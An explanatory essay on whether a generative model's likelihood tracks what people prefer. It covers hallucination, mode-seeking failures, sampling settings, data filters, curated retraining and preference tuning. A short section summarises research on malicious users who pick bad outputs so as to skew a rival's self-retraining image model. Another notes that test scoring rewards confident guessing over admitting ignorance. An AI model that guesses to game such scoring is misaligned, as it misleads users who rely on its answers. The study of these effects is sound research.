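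In the first stage of their tuning, Ouyang and colleagues used ordinary next-token training on answers that people had written. After one pass, the loss on held-back examples began to rise, which is normally a sign to stop. But further passes improved people's ratings, and they trained for 16. The earlier example with words A, B and C shows how this can happen. The model that puts 98 per cent on A has a worse loss than the one that matches the data, but readers who like A best will prefer its output. This stage used only about 13,000 prompts, so the same thing may not happen in pretraining, which uses far more text.

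### Repeating what people get wrong

A model that imitates human writing better will also imitate human mistakes better. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) tested this with *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack, that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. The best model they tested was truthful on 58 per cent of the questions, compared with 94 per cent for people. The largest models were generally the least truthful, and in one family the largest scored 17 percentage points lower than a model 60 times smaller. Larger models did better on ordinary trivia questions with a similar form, so size had not made them worse at answering questions in general.

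The result exaggerates the problem somewhat. Lin and colleagues wrote more than half of the questions by trying them on GPT-3 and discarding most of those it answered correctly. They also counted irrelevant or evasive answers as truthful, which helped small models that rarely gave a definite answer. But one would expect this pattern from the training objective. If most people who write about a remedy believe in it, a model lowers its loss by predicting that the next writer will believe in it too.

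Later models did better, mostly because they were tuned after their initial training. Ouyang and colleagues found that their tuned models gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), the base version of GPT-4 was only slightly better than GPT-3.5 on a multiple-choice form of the test, while the tuned version did much better, scoring about 60 per cent. The questions have been public since 2021, so newer scores may partly reflect memorized answers. A base model may contain the information that a remedy doesn't work and still predict that an online discussion will recommend it.

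### Why a good predictor guesses

Models make factual errors even if their training text contains none. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, give the example of birthdays, which nobody can work out from a name. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong.

Suppose the training text never mentions a certain person's birthday, and a new document begins a sentence with "She was born on". A date will almost certainly follow. The safest prediction gives each of the 365 days the same probability, for a loss of 5.9 nats whatever the date is. A model that put 99 per cent of the probability on an admission of ignorance and divided the rest evenly among the dates would have a loss of 10.5 nats. Low loss therefore requires the even spread, but a date sampled from it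 will be wrong 364 times out of 365.

The resulting error sounds confident even though the model gives each date a probability of less than 0.3 per cent. People who state a birthday usually state it flatly, and the model reproduces their style. A reader sees only one date and cannot tell that the model could as easily have produced any of the others.

Kalai and colleagues extend the argument by connecting writing to a simpler task, telling valid statements from errors. Take a list in which half the statements are valid and half are random errors. One can sort it with a language model by calling a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 ÷ E, where E is the number of possible errors. If V is the number of valid statements, then

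error rate of model's output ≥ 2 × error rate in sorting − V ÷ E − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It is the difference between the total probability that the model gives to statements above the threshold and how often such statements occur in the data. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining makes this difference small. For birthdays that the model has no information about, sorting is no better than tossing a coin, so the first term is close to 1. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so V ÷ E is below 0.003. A well-calibrated model that states these birthdays will therefore get nearly all of them wrong.

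The argument also gives an estimate of the error rate across a whole collection of facts. Facts that appear exactly once indicate how many similar facts the collection has missed, just as a birdwatcher who keeps recording species for the first time can expect to find more. If 20 per cent of birthday facts appear only once, a base model should get at least 20 per cent of them wrong. Kalai and Vempala (2023) proved an earlier version of this bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*. They also found no statistical reason for pretraining to cause errors about facts that appear repeatedly, such as the titles of well-known books, or systematic matters such as arithmetic. Such errors need another explanation, such as a model that represents the problem badly. For example, DeepSeek-V3 answered "2" or "3" in ten attempts to count the letter D in "DEEPSEEK", which has one.

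The objective does not strictly require falsehoods. If the training text is error-free, a model that matches its distribution exactly makes no errors, but learning that distribution would take an impractical amount of data. A model that always says "I don't know" or one that only recites its training text also makes no errors, but both have a poor loss. Developers who can't reach an exact match must therefore choose between lower loss and fewer false statements, and most people with a factual question would choose fewer false statements.

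Later training can reduce these errors, but it doesn't always reward admitting ignorance. Many tests give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A random guess at a birthday earns an average of 1/365 of a point, which is more than "I don't know" earns. Kalai and colleagues think this scoring is a major reason confident errors persist in finished products. They propose that the main tests stop penalising models for expressing uncertainty.

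### Lower loss and more useful models

Despite these exceptions, models with lower loss have often been much better in practice. The most direct evidence comes from *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020), which describes Google's chatbot Meena. People judged whether each reply made sense and was specific to the conversation. Across several versions of Meena, perplexity accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in their judgements. The version with the lowest perplexity scored 72 per cent, compared with 86 per cent for people. Filtering its replies and changing how it sampled them raised the score to 79 per cent, so part of the gap was unrelated to the loss. The versions all shared one design, so one would expect the relationship to be strongest among them.

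Much larger models show a similar pattern. OpenAI measured its base models' loss on a fixed set of text from its own codebase, which it had kept out of training. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model that scored about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Across that whole range, perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among, fell only from about 2.7 to 2.1.

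Cotra and Denain, of the AI evaluation organisation METR, found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's estimate that the decline became between four and ten times faster, depending on how one fits the trend. Mowshowitz cautions that the test set is small and that OpenAI may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, but he thinks the acceleration is probably real.

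Loss and usefulness did not always improve together. Mowshowitz notes that loss barely changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, and concludes that nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that time came from later training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, makes a similar point in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). The table shows some of his figures, as given in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026). A higher capability index is better.

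| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss but only the third-highest capability score. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the difference between GPT-4o and o3 to reinforcement learning. Three successive Claude Sonnet models from Anthropic also differed in capability, scoring 130, 133 and 140, although their losses were nearly equal.

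Capability indices also didn't rise any faster in 2026, when OpenAI's loss began falling faster. According to Techkoll, METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how well they use a long series of output tokens. A model that reasons step by step can score higher on a test even if its base model predicts text no better than before. OpenAI says such reasoning doesn't reduce perplexity, overfeed.news reports.

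None of these figures measures whether people like a model's output. OpenAI's test set consists of code, so its results don't show whether a model's essays are clearer or its jokes funnier. Capability indices mostly record whether a model can complete tasks, and a correct solution can still be tedious to read. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, is struck by how well perplexity tracks "perceived real-world performance", but he is reporting a general impression rather than people's ratings. 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线*, reports that Pachocki accepts that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to real tasks.

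The most plausible connection is indirect. To predict text better, a model has to learn more about its subject matter, and later training can turn this knowledge into answers that people want. Raschka describes pretraining as supplying the knowledge and later training as giving the model access to it, and Kaplan says researchers can use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But a model's loss is a poor guide to how much of this knowledge users will get. The losses of GPT-4o and o3 differ by about 2 nats over a passage of 1,000 tokens, which is less than half the increase in loss from replacing 99 per cent of a good image model's pictures with static.

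## Is the output a model finds most probable the one people like best?

The loss is an average over a collection, but a model also assigns a likelihood to each output it could produce. If log-likelihood were a reward, people would prefer more probable outputs and would like the mode, the most probable output, best. The example of a biased coin shows why people might not want the mode.

Suppose a coin lands heads 60 per cent of the time. The most probable run of 100 tosses, called the mode, is 100 heads, because heads is the likelier result on every toss. The mode has a probability of only about 6.5 × 10⁻²³, so in practice nobody will ever toss it. Any particular run with 60 heads and 40 tails is 11 million times less probable still, but there are about 1.4 × 10²⁸ such runs, and together they have a probability of 8 per cent. The chance of tossing between 50 and 70 heads is 97 per cent.

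For a coin that lands heads 60% of the time, the most probable run of 100 tosses is all heads. Its log-likelihood is −51.1 nats, compared with −67.3 for a run with 60 heads. Nearly all runs score within about 4 nats of the lower figure, in what statisticians call the typical set. A typical run contains about 40 tails, and each one makes it less probable than the all-heads run. Images and texts resemble long runs of tosses because they consist of many details, and any real example has many that were not the most probable choice.

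### Blank pictures, cartoons and blurs

Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, looked for the images to which diffusion models assign the highest likelihoods. An exact search is impractical because, for a 256×256-pixel image, each step would take roughly 400,000 times as much computation as one run of the network. They built an approximate method called the high-density sampler.

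The sampler starts from pure noise and works like an ordinary diffusion sampler until it reaches a noise level that the researchers choose. It then keeps subtracting noise but stops adding the fresh noise that an ordinary sampler mixes in at each step. The fresh noise is what allows one half-formed picture to develop into many different finished ones, so without it there is only one outcome. If images followed a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), this outcome would be almost exactly the most probable completion of the half-formed picture. Real images don't follow one, so Karczewski and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10. At every noise level they tried, the sampler's result was more probable than all 512 ordinary completions.

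The pictures varied with when the sampler stopped adding fresh noise. If it stopped early, while the picture was still mostly noise, the result was a blank image. Stopping at moderate noise levels produced pictures like cartoon drawings, and stopping at low levels produced blurred ones. The models' training sets included photographs of faces and churches, and none contained cartoons. Stable Diffusion 2.1 behaved similarly, even when the researchers began each prompt with "A photo of".

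The high-density samples were far more likely under the model than ordinary ones. For faces, ordinary samples averaged 1.01 bits per colour value, while high-density samples averaged −4.01 at one setting. (The figure can be negative because likelihood is a density here.) Each picture has 196,608 colour values, so the gap is nearly a million bits per picture.

In another experiment, Karczewski and colleagues took 192 photographs of faces and measured the likelihood of each at seven strengths of blur, including none. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blurring raised it more. They also compressed all 1,344 pictures as PNG files, whose size roughly indicates how much information a picture contains. Smaller files had higher likelihoods, and the correlation between likelihood and information content was 97 per cent. Much of this correlation may come from the deliberate blurring,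 so it could be weaker among sharp photographs.

Fine detail may lower an image's likelihood because it can vary in so many ways. A strand of hair could lie in countless slightly different positions, so probability is spread over a vast number of nearly identical sharp portraits, while a smooth patch has far fewer variants. Each particular detailed picture is therefore less likely, even though nearly all real photographs have fine detail. In the same way, each tail makes a particular sequence of tosses less likely when a coin is biased towards heads, even though nearly all long sequences include tails. Some of the effect may also be error, because training does little to check a model's likelihoods for images unlike its data.

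Karczewski and colleagues inspected the images themselves and did not collect ratings. Even without ratings, it is clear that someone who asks for a photograph of a face doesn't want a blank rectangle. Cartoons are less clear-cut, because many people enjoy them even though they are not realistic. If "most face-like" means most probable, searching one of these models for its most face-like image would probably turn up something smooth and featureless.

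### Empty translations and endless repetition

Text researchers had run into the same problem years earlier. *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors* (Stahlberg and Byrne, 2019) examined translations of 2,169 English sentences into German. Translation programs usually looked for a probable output with beam search, which builds several candidates at once and keeps only the most probable few at each step. Beam search can miss the mode, the most probable output of all, so Stahlberg and Byrne devised a search that always finds it. Adding a word to a translation can only lower its probability, so the search can safely abandon any unfinished candidate that is already less probable than the best finished one.

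The most probable translation was empty for 51.8 per cent of the sentences. The BLEU score, an automatic measure of overlap with a human translation, fell from 30.3 with beam search to 2.1 with exact search. Beam search missed the most probable translation for more than half of the sentences, and its translations were much better as a result.

An empty output can be the most probable one because it takes only one step, stopping. Suppose a model gives stopping immediately a probability of one in a thousand, and gives each word of a good 20-word translation a probability of 60 per cent. The whole translation then has a probability of about one in 27,000. Sampling from this model would produce an empty translation only once in a thousand attempts, but choosing the most probable output might produce one every time.

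However, the most probable output is not always bad. When Stahlberg and Byrne restricted exact search to outputs as long as the human translation, its translations scored 37.9 on a subset of the sentences, slightly above the 37.0 of ordinary beam search.

When a language model writes stories or articles, always choosing the most probable next token can make it repeat itself. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, used this method, called greedy decoding, to have GPT-2 continue the openings of web pages. Of the resulting passages, 74 per cent ended in a loop, compared with 0.3 per cent of human passages. The loops continue because each repetition of a phrase raises the probability the model gives to the next one. Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that people naturally write less probable text because they try not to state the obvious.

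Zhang, Duckworth and colleagues (2020), in *Trading Off Diversity and Quality in Natural Language Generation*, had 146 online workers rate the quality of 100 continuations chosen across a wide range of likelihoods. Ratings rose with log-likelihood up to about −58 and then fell, a decline the researchers call the "likelihood trap". The least probable texts were gibberish. For one prompt about an American football team, a sensible continuation had a log-likelihood of −74, while a much more probable one, at −14, soon began copying out the prompt again. Fewer than 0.5 per cent of ordinary samples are probable enough to show this effect, so a user is unlikely to see such text unless the program searches for it.

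### Do newer models have the same problem?

Some of the faults of GPT-2 and the translation systems of 2019 have since become rarer. In *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023), exact search on Meta's LLaMA-7B found that the most probable output was empty for 70.7 per cent of 1,000 instructions. This fell to 16 and 7.7 per cent for two versions that other developers had tuned to answer instructions. The most probable output was empty more often for open-ended questions than for questions with a single correct answer.

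Loops returned with reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested several open models on problems from a mathematics competition for school students. A response counted as looping if it contained the same sequence of 30 tokens at least 20 times. When the program strongly favoured the most probable tokens, a model with 1.5 billion parameters looped in 76 per cent of its responses, and a related model with 32 billion looped in 37 per cent. Another small model looped in 30 per cent, while the larger model whose output it had learned to imitate looped in 4 per cent.

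If the small student model had matched its teacher perfectly, it would have looped as rarely as the teacher did. Pipis and colleagues therefore attribute the looping to errors in learning, and show how minimizing the loss can produce them. Suppose the teacher takes the correct next step in a proof 70 per cent of the time and restates a known fact 30 per cent of the time. The student can't distinguish the correct step from four wrong ones, so its loss is lowest if it gives each of the five steps a probability of 14 per cent and the restatement 30 per cent. The restatement is then the most probable choice, so greedy decoding selects it, and probably selects it again at the next attempt.

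Likelihood can still be informative when it isn't maximised. *Semantic-guided Diverse Decoding for Large Language Model* (2025) sampled answers to 1,500 mathematics and common-sense problems and used a language model to judge whether they were correct. Raising the minimum log-probability for an acceptable answer helped at first, but the benefit levelled off above about −2.5. The paper concludes that it is better to use likelihood to filter out bad answers than to maximise it.

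Zenn and Geiping (2026), in *When are likely answers right?*, report the most detailed recent test, which covers models from the Qwen2.5, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families on six benchmarks. Across different questions, the answers a model gave higher probability were usually correct more often, but this could be because easy questions tend to have answers that are both probable and correct. When they compared 32 answers to the same question, the average correlation between likelihood and correctness was about zero on every benchmark except one, a set of mathematics problems.

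Correctness is only part of what people want, so we can't infer from this which answers they would enjoy reading. But a reward is mainly useful for choosing between answers to the same question, and likelihood was almost no help with that here. The exception may help explain why Li and colleagues could improve a model by training it on its own endogenous reward, since their experiment also used mathematics.

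### Temperature, truncation and guidance

Because a model's most probable output is often bad, most programs sample instead. But Holtzman and colleagues found that sampling in exact proportion to the model's probabilities produced incoherent passages, including one with an invented animal called the "umidauda". They blame the tens of thousands of improbable tokens at each step, whose small probabilities add up.

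*On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) describes how such errors accumulate, because one odd token makes further odd tokens more likely. On encyclopedia articles and stories, models with around 70 billion parameters and much smaller models drifted at nearly the same rate.

The usual remedy is to make probable tokens more probable. Temperature does this by raising each probability to the power 1 ÷ T and rescaling so that they add up to 1. When T is 1, nothing changes, and as T approaches 0 the method becomes greedy decoding. Truncation removes some tokens. Top-k sampling keeps a fixed number of the most probable tokens, while nucleus sampling, which Holtzman and colleagues introduced, keeps the smallest group whose probabilities add up to at least p. The table applies two of these methods to the earlier example, in which the words A, B and C have shares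 of 70, 20 and 10 per cent.

| Method | A | B | C | Average loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling from the full distribution | 70% | 20% | 10% | 0.80 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 91% | 7% | 2% | 0.99 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.9 | 78% | 22% | 0% | Infinite |

Both methods make the loss worse. Nucleus sampling makes it infinite because the writer sometimes uses C, which can no longer occur.

Locally typical sampling applies the idea of the typical set to each token. A token's surprise is minus the logarithm of its probability, and the method keeps the tokens whose surprise is closest to the average, until their probabilities add up to a chosen total. It can discard the most probable token. If one word has a probability of 30 per cent and 70 others have 1 per cent each, the average surprise is 3.6 nats. The common word's surprise is 1.2 nats and each rare word's is 4.6, which is closer to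 the average, so the method adds the rare words first. If the chosen total is 50 per cent, the rare words reach it by themselves and the common word never appears.

In practice, the choice between nucleus sampling and locally typical sampling may matter less than expected. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) calculated how often each method would rule out the token that a human writer actually chose. Averaged over five models, each ruled out 8.8 per cent of human choices at a setting of 0.9. At a setting of 0.2, locally typical sampling ruled out 54.9 per cent.

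Image generators commonly use classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced in 2022. At each step, the network estimates the noise once with the user's description and once without it. The program then combines the two estimates:

estimate without description + w × (estimate with description − estimate without description)

If w is 1, the result is the estimate with the description. A larger w exaggerates the difference that the description makes. For example, if the estimates for one pixel are 0.3 with the description and 0.2 without it, a w of 5 gives 0.7. Pictures made with a larger w usually fit the description better but vary less. Karczewski and colleagues cite a 2024 proposal by Karras and colleagues that guidance works because it avoids images with low likelihood. The cartoons and blurs suggest that a good image generator also has to avoid images with very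 high likelihood.

### Who chooses the settings?

A perfectly trained model has the lowest training loss with a temperature of 1, no truncation and a guidance weight w of 1. Developers who choose other settings need a reason other than the training objective.

One possible reason is to correct the model's mistakes. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that discarding tokens below a suitable probability threshold can guarantee that every remaining token could occur in human text. This kind of correction has the same goal as training, which is to match human writing, and its success doesn't depend on what people like. Holtzman and colleagues judged their settings partly by this standard, comparing GPT-2's output with text written by people.

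| Source of text | Perplexity | Passages ending in a loop |
|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 12.4 | 0.3% |
| Greedy decoding | 1.5 | 73.7% |
| Sampling from the full distribution | 22.7 | 0.2% |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 13.1 | 0.4% |
| Top-k sampling, k = 40, temperature 0.7 | 3.5 | 8.9% |

Nucleus sampling brought the text's perplexity close to that of human writing. The combination in the last row, common at the time, made the text far more predictable than human writing, so it can't be justified as a way to match human text.

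Holtzman and colleagues also had 20 annotators judge each of 200 passages per method, and combined the judgements with the model's probabilities in a score called HUSE, which measures how hard the text is to distinguish from human writing. The annotators favoured the output of truncated methods, but these methods matched human text poorly. They gave no probability to many words that people use, so their HUSE scores were at first close to zero. The researchers had to mix some of the full distribution back in to get a useful comparison.

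Zhang and colleagues make the role of preference explicit. They define the goal of generation as

average human rating + λ × diversity

where diversity is the entropy of the output and λ says how much variety is worth. They suggest a high λ for conversation and a low one for translation or summaries, where accuracy matters more. To compare 20 combinations of method and setting, they collected more than 38,000 ratings. Nucleus sampling did best when quality mattered most, and all the methods performed similarly when diversity did. A person has to choose λ, because nothing in next-token training determines how much variety a reader wants.

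Developers can also choose settings with automatic scores, or by trying several values and looking at the results. Either way, they are choosing which outputs they prefer, so a preference enters during sampling, through a few numbers they can change without retraining the model. Later tuning can have some of the same effects as truncation. Cao, Valiant and Liang found that tuning models to follow instructions lowered the entropy of their output and raised their loss on human text.

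### Can log-likelihood still be a reward?

Under the exponential formula, the more probable of two answers to a prompt always has the higher reward, by β times the difference in log-likelihood. For the continuations about the football team, the log-likelihood of the copied prompt is 60 nats higher than that of the sensible text. The Bradley–Terry formula therefore predicts that almost everyone would choose the copy if β = 1, and that 65 per cent would even if β = 0.01.

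We could try to repair the reward by cutting it off at the likelihood where ratings begin to fall. Zhang and colleagues did this, discarding every text with a log-likelihood above −58 and favouring the most probable of the rest. The result was still worse than ordinary sampling methods, and they had needed human ratings to find the cut-off. We could instead reward outputs whose likelihood is typical. This would exclude both looping text and blurry images, but Theis showed that it lets through other strange outputs.

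Defenders of the training objective can reply that it is only meant to make the model match a distribution. A perfect model of the biased coin should give 100 heads a higher probability than any other run, so this is not a fault in the model. Yoshida and colleagues show that the same applies to text. Suppose there are 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts for a scientific paper, and that one training example in a trillion is one of ten equally common bad outputs, such as an empty page. Each bad output then has a probability of one in ten trillion, while each good abstract has a probability of less than one in 10³⁰. A perfect model's most probable output is therefore bad, but a user who samples from the model will almost always receive a good abstract.

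Their argument can also favor the mode. If writers misspell one word in ten at random, a perfect model's 100-word stories will contain ten mistakes on average, and only about one in 38,000 will contain none. The mode has no mistakes, and most readers would prefer it. Whether people like the mode or the samples better therefore depends on the kind of fault in the data, which the model's loss does not reveal.

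The reply is right about what the objective does. If we accept it, we can still claim that developers chose the objective because they like the samples it leads to, but not that the model ranks outputs by preference. If 100 heads can rightly be the most probable run without being the best one, then an output's probability doesn't tell us how good it is. Nor do people want output that matches human writing exactly, since they often choose a temperature below 1, which makes the match worse.

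## How do people's choices enter the training data and the later tuning?

Developers can change a model's output by choosing its training data, as well as by choosing a temperature after training. In the earlier example, the words A, B and C made up 70, 20 and 10 per cent of cases. If an editor deletes half of the passages that use A, the shares become 54, 31 and 15 per cent, and cross-entropy trains the model to match those new shares. The loss formula is the same, but the model now reflects the editor's dislike of A.

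If a filter keeps each item x with probability k(x), then

P after filtering(x) = P before filtering(x) × k(x) ÷ (share of all items kept)

We can therefore recover the filter's ranking by dividing the new probabilities by the old ones. We can't recover it from the new probabilities alone, because A is still the most common word after the editor's deletions, even though it is the one the editor dislikes.

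### Filters for images

The first version of Stable Diffusion learned from images that a program had scored for attractiveness. LAION, a non-profit that publishes large collections of web images, built the program from people's ratings, from 1 to 10, of how much they liked a picture. *LAION-Aesthetics* (Schuhmann, 2022) reports that of 2.37 billion images with English captions, 600 million had a predicted score of at least 5, and 625,000 had a score of at least 6.5. Stable Diffusion's developers trained on the 600 million.

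*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) traced where the ratings came from. About 60 per cent of the rated pictures were photographs from an English-language photo contest site, with around 210 ratings each. Another 34 per cent were AI-generated pictures rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, and the 50 most active of them supplied 87.4 per cent of those ratings. Eighteen volunteers rated the rest, a set of logos.

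The contest voters judged photographs against a theme, and entries for themes such as fear tended to get lower scores. The program treats these votes as if they measured how much people like a picture in general. Schuhmann, who founded LAION, chose a simple linear program because he found its ranking of images the most appealing, although other versions predicted the ratings slightly better.

Taylor and colleagues ran the program on 249,351 images from the Metropolitan Museum of Art in New York. Only 177 scored 6.5 or more, and none of those came from the museum's African, Islamic, Egyptian, or Greek and Roman departments. Many images from these departments show objects rather than paintings, which may partly explain this. But the program also ranked paintings by how realistic they were. It gave 6.5 or more to 208 of 214 street scenes by Edouard Cortès, one of 762 works by Picasso and none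 of 479 by Dalí. The median score for abstract paintings was 4.94, so a cut-off of 5 would remove at least half of them.

A generator trained on images that pass such a filter will produce fewer abstract pictures than one trained on unfiltered web images. Some of its realism therefore comes from the taste of contest voters and AI enthusiasts, and the rest comes from the photographs people put online.

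### Filters for text

Developers of text models often decide which web pages to keep by using a classifier, a program that scores pages for quality. The classifier learns what counts as quality from examples. The developers of OLMo 2, an open text model, used a classifier called DCLM. According to *Gaperon* (2025), DCLM learned to distinguish ordinary web text from a mixture of AI-generated instructions and high-scoring posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. Reddit users who voted for clear explanations therefore influenced which web pages OLMo 2 learned from, presumably without thinking about AI training.

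Such filters can also favour text that resembles test questions. If a developer keeps only the top 5 per cent of pages and a leaked test question is among them, the question becomes about 20 times more likely to appear in any given batch of training text.

Other classifiers learn to predict a language model's scores. *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?* (2026) describes filters trained on scores from 0 to 5 that a model such as Llama-3-70B gives pages for educational value. Rewriting a page in the style of Wikipedia can raise its score enough to pass the filter. Any human preference enters these filters indirectly, because people's ratings helped tune the language model whose scores are used to train them.

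Filtering improves models' test results, and *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) finds that it does so mainly by removing bad pages, not by bringing the data closer to the classifier's good examples. Filtered data sometimes even works better than those examples. This suggests that what developers choose to treat as bad matters at least as much as what they choose to treat as good.

### Retraining on the outputs people pick

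Midjourney, an image generator, shows users four images for each prompt and lets them enlarge the one they like. The JourneyDB dataset contains only enlarged images, so a model trained on it learns from users' choices. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) works out what happens if developers repeat this, training each new model on the outputs that people picked from the last one.

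They assume that the model generates K candidates and that the user picks candidate x with probability

exp(r(x)) ÷ (sum of exp(r) over all K candidates)

This is the earlier exponential formula, with β = 1 and only K outputs to choose from. The next model trains on the picks with the ordinary likelihood objective, so if it learns perfectly, it reproduces their distribution. Any of the K candidates could be the pick, so

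new P(x) = P(x) × average of [K × exp(r(x)) ÷ (exp(r(x)) + sum of exp(r) over the other candidates)]

Let M be the average of exp(r) over everything the old model produces. When K is large, the sum in the denominator is close to K × M, and K cancels:

new P(x) = P(x) × exp(r(x)) ÷ M

Each round multiplies the distribution by exp(r) and rescales it to add up to 1. Doing this t times is the same as multiplying the original distribution once by exp(t × r) and rescaling.

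Suppose a model starts by producing mountain scenes and city scenes equally often, and users' reward for mountains is higher by ln 2, or 0.69. Since exp(ln 2) is 2, the ratio of mountains to cities doubles each round.

| Rounds | Ratio of mountains to cities | Share of mountains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 2 | 67% |
| 2 | 4 | 80% |
| 3 | 8 | 89% |
| 10 | 1,024 | 99.9% |

The preference behind these figures is mild. A user who sees one picture of each kind chooses the city a third of the time. After ten rounds, though, one picture in 1,025 shows a city. Each round of curation applies the same mild preference again, so the less popular kind almost disappears, although many users would probably like to see it sometimes.

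Choosing among fewer candidates slows this down. With four candidates, as on Midjourney, the share of mountains after the first round is 63 per cent instead of 67, and with two it is 58. Ferbach and colleagues show that with K candidates, no output can become more than K times as probable in one round. They also prove that the process eventually leaves only the outputs with the highest reward among those the first model could produce. The process therefore can't introduce a kind of picture that the first model never makes, even if people would like it.

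The researchers tested the theory by repeatedly retraining a flow-matching model on CIFAR-10, a dataset of pictures in ten classes. In each round the model generated 50,000 pictures, and a simulated user kept 2,500 of them. In one run, the user's reward was an image classifier's estimate that a picture showed an aeroplane, and aeroplanes came to dominate the generated pictures within ten rounds. In another, the reward was the classifier's confidence in whichever class it thought most likely. This reward wasn't designed to favour any class, but the classifier was more confident about some classes than others, so the mixture became increasingly uneven. Because the user was simulated, these runs test the mathematics of selection but not whether people choose as the formula assumes.

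Adding real data can keep one kind of image from taking over. If half of every training set is real photographs, split equally between mountains and cities, the ideal share of mountains settles at 64 per cent. Ferbach and colleagues saw a similar effect with two parts real data to one part curated output. The ten classes stayed roughly equal, while the average reward rose and then levelled off.

### Malicious users and changing tastes

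Real data keeps a model close to the photographs, but not necessarily to what users want. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data*, Wei and Zhang (2025) studied the case of a company paying people to pick bad outputs on a rival's service. They show that the average of exp(r), where r is the reward, still rises if the malicious users' exponential rewards are positively correlated with those of genuine users. The rise is not guaranteed if the correlation is negative.

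The effect of a malicious preference depends on how strong it is as well as how many people hold it. Under Wei and Zhang's formula, if 20 per cent of users prefer cities as strongly as the others prefer mountains, cities still disappear eventually. If that 20 per cent give cities a reward ln 8 higher than mountains, mountains level off at 71 per cent of the output.

In their CIFAR-10 experiment, simulated users liked aeroplanes best and ranked the other nine classes below them. When the researchers reversed 20 per cent of the preference labels at random, the model still produced a reasonable share of aeroplanes and cars. When an algorithm chose which labels to reverse, the model eventually produced mainly the three classes users liked least. Mixing in real pictures moved the classes back towards their shares in CIFAR-10 but did not restore the users' ranking.

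Users' tastes may also change as they see more of a model's output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) adds this to the theory by moving users' preferences slightly towards the average features of the latest output after each round. Without real data, the model can end up producing only one item, with users' preferences matching it exactly. This could be any item, depending on where the process began. Users surveyed at that point would be satisfied, but partly because the model had shaped their preferences.

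Wei and colleagues ran 20 rounds on CIFAR-10, moving the simulated preferences by 1 per cent each time. The share of aeroplanes rose from about 10 per cent to over 95 per cent when users initially preferred aeroplanes, and cats came to dominate when users initially preferred cats. Aeroplanes had also come to dominate in Ferbach and colleagues' experiment, where preferences were fixed, so changing preferences did not cause most of this shift. Wei and colleagues found that faster adaptation mainly made preferences move sooner.

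When real pictures made up 90 per cent of each training set, both starting points led to nearly equal classes. The theory also predicts a single outcome if there is enough real data, but at the experiment's settings it guarantees this only when curated output makes up less than one ten-billionth of the training data. Wei and colleagues acknowledge that their constants describe the worst case.

### Preference tuning

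Curation changes a model without anyone writing down a reward. Preference tuning estimates the reward explicitly. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, applied it to text at OpenAI. People first compare several outputs for the same prompt. The developers then train a reward model, a network that predicts these comparisons, usually with the Bradley–Terry formula. Finally, they tune the text model to raise

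average reward − β × KL(tuned model, original model)

The second term is the KL penalty, which grows as the tuned model moves away from the original. The smaller β is, the more the reward dominates and the further the model can move.

Ideal tuning, as mentioned earlier, multiplies the original probabilities by exp(r ÷ β) and rescales them. To derive this, write p for the tuned model's probabilities and p0 for the original's. The quantity to maximise is the average, over outputs drawn from p, of

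r − β log(p ÷ p0)

= −β log(p ÷ (p0 × exp(r ÷ β)))

Now define p* as p0 × exp(r ÷ β) ÷ Z, where Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. The average becomes

β log Z − β × KL(p, p*)

The first term doesn't depend on p. The KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when p equals p*, so p* is the optimum. *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026) describes this kind of tuning as reweighting the pretrained distribution by the estimated reward.

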